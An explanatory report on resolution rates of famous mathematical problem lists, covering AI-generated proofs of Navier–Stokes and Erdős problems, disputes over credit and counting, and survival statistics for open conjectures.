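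Smale's 16th problem is the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns maps that take n complex numbers to n others using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the map can be undone near each point. Keller asked whether a single polynomial map can then undo it everywhere. A counterexample in July 2026 showed that some such maps have no polynomial inverse.

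Checking a counterexample to this conjecture is much easier than checking a long proof. Someone has to confirm that the determinant is a non-zero constant and find two different points that the map sends to the same place. A counterexample in n variables also gives one in any larger number of variables, because a map can leave the extra variables unchanged, but it does not settle the question for fewer. Smale asked about every n, so the problem on his list is resolved.

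The number of solved problems on Smale's list has risen from three to six, and the new solutions include the Riemann hypothesis (his 1st problem) and Navier–Stokes (his 15th). Researchers solved as many of his problems in about five months as in the previous 27 years. However, this rise is not independent of the progress on the Millennium list, because four problems are on both lists: the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture, Navier–Stokes, and P versus NP. Three of Smale's six solved problems are also the three solved Millennium problems.

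### The first Millennium prize

The financier Landon Clay founded the Clay Mathematics Institute with the mathematician Arthur Jaffe in 1998, and two years later set aside $7 million for the seven problems. Until 2026, the only one anyone had solved was the Poincaré conjecture, which states that a closed three-manifold must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

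Perelman's proof used Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982. The flow gradually changes a manifold's shape so that its curvature evens out, roughly as heat spreads through a piece of metal. Hamilton could not complete the argument because the flow can break down, for example where a thin neck pinches off. Perelman showed what the breakdowns look like, so that a mathematician can cut out the neck, cap the ends and restart the flow. If every loop can shrink to a point, the manifold vanishes after a finite time and a finite number of cuts. Working backwards shows that it was a sphere. The method also proved Thurston's geometrization conjecture, so the same work resolved a question on three of the five lists.

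Perelman put his first paper online in 2002, but the institute did not award the prize until 2010, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) recounts. He declined it. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own, had not shared the award.

### An AI-generated answer on Navier–Stokes

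The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The two terms on the left give the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or if its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup.

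Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official Navier–Stokes problem as four statements, and proving any one of them wins the prize. Statements A and B say that smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, A in unlimited space and B in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down in the same two settings, but they allow a smooth outside force. A and C could therefore both be true, and a proof of C would win the prize without settling whether flows with no outside force stay smooth.

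On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, with a version in Lean. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if the region halves in width in every direction while the fluid's speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy halves.

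The difficult part is keeping the force smooth. A mathematician can choose almost any flow that blows up and calculate the force needed to produce it from the equations, but that force will usually blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become very large, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

The basic strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built a singularity from an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution on its own. By 2023 they had used this method to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Their combined force was not smooth enough for the Millennium problem, and the AI system overcame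 this last obstacle. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story.

### An attempt on all six open problems

On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all six open ones, along with some easier questions. The model ran as many separate agents, which were divided into groups. Each agent could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in its group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that the groups worked towards opposite answers.

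About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to solve one of the easier questions, a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the six problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

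The system used about 300 billion tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, while Daily Baltic reports an estimate of at least $10 million. Both figures exceed the prize, which OpenAI said it would not claim.

OpenAI announced no solution to the other five, but the experiment is weak evidence of how hard they are because the researchers cut those attempts short. In October, OpenAI released several hundred results, including some that Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls advances related to three of the five. One of the three was the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge announced his full proof of it in November.

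### The dispute over concurrent work

The rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster announced that they had found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. They had planned to write it up properly but hurried after OpenAI heard about it. Buckmaster apologized that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

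Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts the pair had kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It first said that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. No outside body has published an investigation that settles the matter.

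The proofs give each side some support. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said the model solved its Euler problem by a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but its full Navier–Stokes solution did follow a method similar to theirs. Since both teams drew on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, the similarity is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. The dispute may affect how mathematicians work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished discoveries.

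### How firmly is the problem settled?

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a two-year wait, so it could not award a prize before late 2028. Under the rules, the institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it may include those people in the award. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule on the social network Mathstodon and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Discussing the Riemann prize, on which the institute had made no decision, its president, Martin Bridson, said in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

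By early December 2026, the Navier–Stokes proof had less outside confirmation than the Riemann proof. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as Fefferman's. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this publicly for the Riemann hypothesis. For Navier–Stokes, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, summarizing the BBC, reports that people had not yet verified the solution with the same confidence. Counting the problem as resolved for now seems reasonable given the Lean check and the institute's wording, but it is the least secure entry in the table. Without it, the Millennium rate falls from 43% to 29% and Smale's from 33% to 28%.

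The status of Smale's version is even less certain. In its short form, his question was whether the equations have a unique smooth solution for all time, with no mention of an outside force. In a 79-page paper posted on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claim a blowup with no force. If they are right, the paper answers Smale's question on any reading. Nobody outside the team can check it fully yet, because a key step depends on an unreleased file of numerical data.

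MathWorld lists the mass gap, one of the remaining Millennium problems, as open. The problem is whether the equations behind the nuclear forces imply a smallest possible particle mass. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture also have no accepted solution.

### How fast answers emptied the study of foliations

After the September announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Thurston described a much smaller precedent for their fear in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He wrote the essay in reply to an article in which Arthur Jaffe, later a co-founder of the Clay Institute, and Frank Quinn criticized mathematicians for announcing results without full proofs.

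Thurston began his career in the 1970s by studying foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly like the pages of a book, though the layers can curve. The surface of a doughnut can be divided into curves in this way, but the surface of a sphere cannot. Thurston proved that a closed manifold of any dimension has a foliation with layers one dimension lower exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. For surfaces, this is the V − E + F of Lakatos's polyhedron example, which is 0 for the doughnut and 2 for the sphere. Charles Ehresmann and Georges Reeb founded the subject in France, and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019) traces several of the major problems that Thurston solved to French mathematics.

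Thurston proved this and other major theorems so quickly that he could not write them all up. He recalled that within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another not to go into foliations because he was cleaning the subject out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". Graduate students stopped choosing it, and he soon moved on as well.

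Judged by its resolution rate alone, foliation theory was doing extremely well, but it lost people willing to work on its remaining questions. Thurston wrote that many interesting and probably approachable questions remained, and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced faster if more people had kept working on foliations. By his account, this was not the case that worried Hilbert, in which a field answers its questions and does not replace them.

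Thurston blamed the conventional style of his papers, which assumed background knowledge few readers had and so made the subject hard for newcomers to enter. He also blamed his assumption that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and needed credit for theorems of their own. Both problems could recur with AI-generated proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that Lean serves as a time-stamp in the Navier–Stokes papers, letting researchers claim a theorem before they have explained it properly.

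When Thurston turned to three-manifolds, he deliberately changed how he worked. He spent much of his time explaining his way of thinking, circulated lecture notes widely, and did not rush to publish every proof he knew, which left results for others to find. He also published his list of questions in 1982, and other mathematicians answered most of them.

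## What do the Erdős problems show about counting solutions?

The lists described so far have between 4 and 24 entries, so one disputed problem can shift a resolution rate by several percentage points. A public database records the status of more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), so a single dispute hardly affects its resolution rate. The database's totals have become a popular measure of how good AI systems are at mathematics, but they depend heavily on which problems it includes and who has looked at them.

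Erdős posed his questions in papers and letters, often with a prize of between $10 and thousands of dollars. Most are about whole numbers, or about networks and other finite arrangements. In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them for his own use and put a couple of hundred on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he hoped modern techniques would resolve the more obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems. Unlike Hilbert, Bloom did not select the questions for importance. He also included many that mathematicians had already solved, so the share marked as solved is not a resolution rate in the sense used for the earlier lists.

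### How a problem gets its status

Bloom sometimes had to work out what Erdős meant, and Bloom's wording determines what counts as an answer. He and Terence Tao maintain the data, and contributors report new solutions and old references. Willems's site *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which tracks changes to the database, listed 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026. People or AI systems had resolved 576 of them, proving 336, disproving 139 and solving 101 in some other way. Of the other 645, 593 were simply open and 52 had a more specific label. For example, a "falsifiable" problem is one that a single counterexample would settle, and a "decidable" problem is one that mathematicians have reduced to a finite calculation, which may be far too long to run.

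The total depends on how these labels are grouped. Three of the 645 are independent of the standard axioms of set theory, so by the definitions used earlier they have dissolved. Huschenbeth (2026), in a discussion among Lean users, noted that the website colours only open, falsifiable and verifiable problems as open, with at least one exception. By that rule, 625 problems would have been open in October, and the resolved share would be 49% instead of 47%. Five of the unresolved problems already had a Lean proof, which does not change a problem's status automatically because a person may still have to review it.

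### Stock and flow

The table combines Willems's first and latest snapshots with two published counts. The January count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), and the August count comes from Quanta Magazine.

| Date | Problems | Resolved | Unresolved | Resolved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 | 35% |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | 41% |
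| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | 46% |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | 47% |

The January row may not be quite comparable with the others. Willems's monthly changes add up to only 472 resolved problems by the end of that month, so the two counts probably group some labels differently.

Over the whole period the resolved total rose by 224, yet the unresolved total also rose, by five. Willems separates changes of status from new entries, and from his figures one can reconstruct both totals:

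Resolved: 352 + 177 marked resolved + 54 added as already resolved − 6 reopened − 1 removed = 576

Unresolved: 640 − 177 marked resolved + 176 added as unresolved + 6 reopened = 645

The tracker also shows the figure "86 fewer", which is the drop in the number of resolved problems without a Lean proof, from 349 to 263. A reader could easily mistake it for a drop in the number of open problems.

Erdős died in 1996, so the 176 new entries in the second line are old questions that Bloom and his contributors had only just catalogued. They did not arise from the 177 questions that were answered, so the near-equal numbers are not evidence of a healthy field in Hilbert's sense. A fixed starting list gives a fairer test. Of the 640 problems unresolved in September 2025, at most 177, or 28%, had been resolved thirteen months later. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the 177 were added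 to the database after the first snapshot.

### When "open" means that nobody has looked

On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained the proof from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Barreto believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

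The label "open" is weaker evidence that a problem is unsolved than it sounds. Feng and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Their study, led by Google DeepMind, shows how often such searches miss existing solutions.

In one week of December 2025, Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, attempted all 700 problems then marked open. After checking its own proofs in ordinary language, it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. The other 13 correctly answered the intended question.

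Nine of those 13 matched existing solutions. Aletheia had found the published solution in five cases, and in the other four it produced its own argument before the team discovered an earlier one. That left four apparently new results, two of which answered only part of a problem. The team had earlier counted nine new results, but the number fell as they and outside experts found more earlier work. The team's own experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

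Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 contest used to select China's olympiad team. Finding such a solution raises the resolved total, even though the mathematics may be decades old. The January share of 41% therefore understated what mathematicians knew, and part of the later rise comes from literature searches.

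### The missing denominator

AI companies tend to announce only the problems their systems solved. Drawing on a lecture by Tao, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Aletheia's four new results look less impressive given that it tried 700 problems, a success rate of 0.6%.

A second Google DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its system AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs in Lean, had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The 353 were all the open Erdős statements then in a public library of conjectures written in Lean. That library often splits a problem into parts or adds easier and harder variants. The nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The system had settled two of the three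 parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. The answer to problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density".

Bloom had long objected to using his whole database to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. So he and Tom Adamczewski of the research organization Epoch AI selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Bloom's condition was that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

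GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems. It disproved problem 74, about infinite networks, for $218 and proved problem 126, about prime factors of sums, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Running Astra on the benchmark cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution including failed attempts.

| System | Questions tried | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
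| Aletheia | 700 problems marked open | 4 new results, two of them partial | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Lean statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures chosen for importance | 2 | 2.9% |

AlphaProof Nexus and Astra have almost the same success rate on Erdős problems, but the percentages leave out most of the difference between them, which is how the problems were chosen. AlphaProof Nexus was tested on the problems that volunteers happened to have written in Lean, and Astra on the ones Bloom most wanted answered.

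Astra solved three more of the 68 with larger budgets and repeated attempts. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and so on have this property, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that no set could make N smaller than this by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough. The five solutions together cost more than $220,000 in computing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records 172 attempts and no successes on most of the other conjectures.

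These results soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. This figure is not directly comparable to Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions from anyone at any cost. Still, solving 25% in less than three months is striking, given that Bloom had picked the problems partly because they looked hard.

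### How much should an important answer count?

The unit distance conjecture, number 90 in the database, affected mathematics much more than most of the entries around it. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that however n points are arranged on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

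Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that a set of numbers must produce many different sums or products. Their counterexample works for real numbers, and the question for whole numbers is still open.

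In the database, the unit distance conjecture and the olympiad exercise each count as one problem out of 1,221. Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the AI-solved problems were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of known techniques, but they single out the solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 as a watershed. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI systems had solved only three to five problems of the calibre of his 68. From September 2025 to the end of August 2026, the tracker recorded 163 changes to resolved status from all sources.

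The total can rise a long way without any progress on the important problems. The 68 conjectures Bloom chose come from 65 numbered problems. If someone had solved every other problem in the August database but none of these 65, the resolved share would have reached 95%.

Weighting the problems would help, but mathematicians would have to agree on the weights. Erdős's prizes could serve as a scale, since the amounts reflected his view of a problem's difficulty or importance. Bloom's selection includes many problems with no prize and omits some with large ones. He calls his choice very personal and subjective, and acknowledges a bias towards his favourite topics. Seven of the problems, for instance, concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One new idea might conceivably settle all seven, which would raise the count by seven for a single advance.

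### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The same difficulties arose on a larger scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. They included claimed proofs of several famous conjectures well beyond Erdős's subjects. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the success rate is about 9%, but this is only a rough guide because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

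The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

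Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the others to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reviewers disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better.

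Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Readers could then calculate a success rate, but that might not be enough. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, some of the 372 are not evidence about any open-problem list, because nobody had published those questions as open before the answers appeared. Epoch AI's count of 17 out of 68 avoids this problem because Bloom chose the questions in August.

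As of 17 October, the database did not fully reflect the release. Willems records no status changes in the first half of that month, so his latest total of 576 probably omits some problems that OpenAI's model had already solved.

### New tools and new attention

From January 2024 through August 2025, 111 problems in the database changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Over the next thirteen months, the average was more than 13 a month. The monthly totals varied widely, with 28 changes in October 2025, three in November, 28 in January 2026 and three in June. These are the dates when someone updated the database, and the solutions may be much older.

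Better AI systems are an obvious explanation, but the list also became far better known at the same time. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, which let professional mathematicians and hobbyists work on problems together. In October OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems marked open, and attention to the list then rose sharply. By early 2026 AI companies were using the database as an informal benchmark. Some of the problems had probably been easy for decades, and now hundreds of people had a reason to try them and a tool that made trying easy. A forecast that assumed the same chance of a solution every month would have missed both the jump and the quiet months.

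The benchmark of 68 problems shows more clearly what the tools contributed, because all five models were given the same problems with the same nominal budget. Differences in attention cannot explain why Astra solved two and the others none. Luck is also unlikely to explain Astra's own results, since it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. But the other models had only one attempt at each of those two problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

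The new tools have also changed who works on the list. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Tao has also stepped away from the Erdős community to concentrate on other work. Mathematicians left foliation theory for a similar reason when Thurston was answering its questions faster than they could, but the Erdős problems have also drawn newcomers. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He enjoys simplifying and generalizing the proofs it gives him. Price, who left university before finishing his degree, says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the models' solutions,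 so he and Barreto look for mathematicians willing to check them.

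## How long do hard mathematical questions usually stay open?

Whether a list's resolution rate is high or low depends on how long such questions normally take. Two studies of well-known conjectures suggest that before 2026 mathematicians resolved between 0.6% and 1% of the open ones each year. At those rates it would take 70 to 117 years to resolve half of a list, and it would be normal for a short list to go a decade without an answer. Both studies used small, incomplete datasets, and the AI results of 2026 have probably raised the rate.

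### Counting the questions that are still open

In New Scientist in 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They based this on how long 18 solved problems had taken. A reader objected that the slowest problems were missing from their data because nobody had solved them yet.

A conjecture posed 60 years ago and still open has a waiting time of at least 60 years. Statisticians call such data censored. The same thing happens in a medical trial when a patient leaves before dying, and the researchers know only that the patient lived at least until then.

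Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 30, while two more are still open after 20 and 60 years. The solved ones took 20 years on average. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard correction for censoring, also includes the open ones, counting each conjecture for as long as it has been observed. One of the four was solved at year 10, so the estimated share still open drops to 75%. Only two conjectures count at year 30, because one of the open ones has been observed for only 20 years. One of those two was solved that year, which halves the estimated share to 37.5%.

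A simpler estimate assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an open question has the same chance of resolution every year, however old it is. The rate is the number of resolutions divided by the total years of waiting, here 2 ÷ (10 + 20 + 30 + 60), or about 1.7% a year. The average wait is the inverse of the rate, 60 years, which is three times the average for the solved conjectures alone. If h is the hazard rate and t the number of years:

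Share resolved after t years = 1 − exp(−ht)

The term exp(−ht) is the share still open, which shrinks by the same proportion each year.

### Two studies of well-known conjectures

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open, after leaving out 16 whose dates they could not establish. The number of conjectures posed had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. This growth makes long waits hard to study, because most conjectures are too recent to have stayed open for long.

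The data also contained suspiciously few conjectures with waits between a few years and a few decades, so they dropped all waits under 20 years. They then simulated histories in which the rate of new conjectures grew by 2% a year and each conjecture had a random waiting time. A constant 1% chance of being solved each year reproduced the real data best, including the ratio of 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same ratio. If the supply of conjectures grows by 2% a year and mathematicians resolve 1% of the open ones each year, the solved share settles at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.02), or a third, compared with 34% (42 of 122) in the data.

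Three other distributions fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette kept the constant rate because it was the simplest. They claimed only that they could not reject it, and they thought the data were too poor to support a meaningful conclusion. Hisano and Sornette (2013) published a version in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* under the title *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

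They also put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, which looks too high for their model. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. But the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the chance for the remaining 12 is only 11%. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but that growth would have had to raise the rate above 4% a year to give 41% over 12 years.

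The other study comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator and found that a constant rate of resolution fitted the data closely, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, about 0.6% of open conjectures are resolved each year, and the average wait is 169 years. The two studies agree to within a factor of two, but both sampled Wikipedia, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the samples were independent.

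*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the time taken to prove a conjecture had changed, using 61 conjectures proved since 1960. It found no significant trend, although the number of publications had grown exponentially. It left out open and disproved conjectures, so its results don't show how long an open question will last. The median wait in its table is about 33 years, less than half the 69 years that a 1% rate implies.

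### What a short list can show

The table shows the formula's results for the two estimated rates and for a much faster one. The last column assumes that the five questions are independent.

| Hazard rate | Half-life | Resolved after 10 years | Resolved after 126 years | Chance that five questions show no resolution in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% a year | 117 years | 6% | 53% | 74% |
| 1% a year | 69 years | 10% | 72% | 61% |
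| 5% a year | 14 years | 39% | Over 99% | 8% |

If each question has a 1% chance of being resolved each year, a list of five will more likely than not show no resolution after a decade. At 5% a year, the chance of no resolution is still 8%. With 95% confidence, ten years without an answer rule out only rates above about 6% a year. Ruling out a 1% rate would take 60 years. AI alignment's best-known early list, from 2016, has five problems and is ten years old, so finding none of them resolved would be weak evidence about the field unless there was reason to expect fast answers.

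A longer list gives more evidence. If each question has a 1% chance of being resolved each year, a list of 100 independent questions should have nine or ten resolutions after a decade, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000.

### Does one rate fit Hilbert's list?

The 1% model predicts that mathematicians would have resolved 72% of Hilbert's problems after 126 years, or between 16 and 17 of the 23. MacTutor's assessment, which counts partial and disputed solutions, gives 17, close to the prediction. The strictest review of 2026 gives seven. The model fits that count badly, because if the problems were independent, the chance of seven or fewer solutions under the model would be about 1 in 20,000.

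A lower constant rate of 0.3% a year would fit the strict count. It would also fit the dates fairly well. At that rate, about four of the seven solutions would have come by 1963, halfway through the period. Four had come by then, or five if one counts Plemelj's mistaken solution of the 21st problem. But seven solutions are too few to show that the rate was constant.

Turning the formula round gives the constant rate that would explain each list's record:

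h = −ln(1 − share resolved) ÷ t

| List | Resolved | Years | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau, to 2025 | 0 of 4 | 113 | 0% |
| Hilbert, strict coding | 7 of 23 | 126 | 0.3% |
| Smale, to 2025 | 3 of 18 | 27 | 0.7% |
| Hilbert, generous coding | 17 of 23 | 126 | 1.1% |
| Garey and Johnson, to 2025 | 10 of 12 | 46 | 3.9% |
| Thurston, to 2012 | 22 of 24 | 30 | 8.3% |

Smale's list fits the two studies well, but most of the others do not. If each problem had a 1% chance of being solved each year, Landau's four problems had only about a 1% chance of all staying open until 2025, and the problems on Thurston's list were solved eight times as fast as this rate predicts. The rate seems to depend on the kind of question the author chose, as the previous comparison of these lists suggested.

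The rate at which open questions are answered also falls over time when a list mixes easy and hard ones, even if each question's own rate is constant. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes the general result. Suppose each question in half of a list has a 5% chance of being answered each year, and each question in the other half has a 0.2% chance. The average starts at 2.6%. After 50 years, mathematicians have answered most of the easy half, and the average for the remaining questions is about 0.6%. Someone who extrapolated from the first decade would expect far too many answers later.

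In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), Lipton and Regan make a related objection to the constant rate. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random point in the time it stays open, there is a 75% chance that no more than three quarters of that time has passed, in which case it will stay open for at least a third as long again as it already has. So a conjecture that has been open for 300 years has a 75% chance of staying open for another 100, compared with 37% at a constant rate of 1% a year. The random-moment assumption is doubtful, since people tend to hear of a conjecture because it is famous or has just been solved. Even without it, though, a mixture of easy and hard questions would give old conjectures better odds of staying open than a constant rate does.

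*Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), a public dataset of 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022, estimates the probability that mathematicians will solve each one by 2027 and by 2032. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which a question that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being resolved in the next year. That chance falls from about 4.5% after 20 years to 1% after 98. The dataset forecasts, with 90% confidence, that between 11 and 24 of the conjectures will be resolved within five years, whereas a constant 1% chance per year predicts about ten. The five years end in November 2027, and AI systems may affect the number resolved by then, which would make it harder to tell which rate fits better.

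### More mathematicians, and fame

A critic of the original New Scientist estimate argued in 2011 that the rate can't have stayed constant, because there were more mathematicians than before and they had better tools. Hisano and Sornette accepted the point and built population growth into their simulation. The number of conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so the number of people available for each new conjecture may have changed little. They admitted that world population probably understates the growth in the number of mathematicians. Solutions in their data grew faster than conjectures, by about 3.5% a year, which might mean the rate rose. But solutions would grow faster for a while even at a constant rate, because they start later than conjectures.

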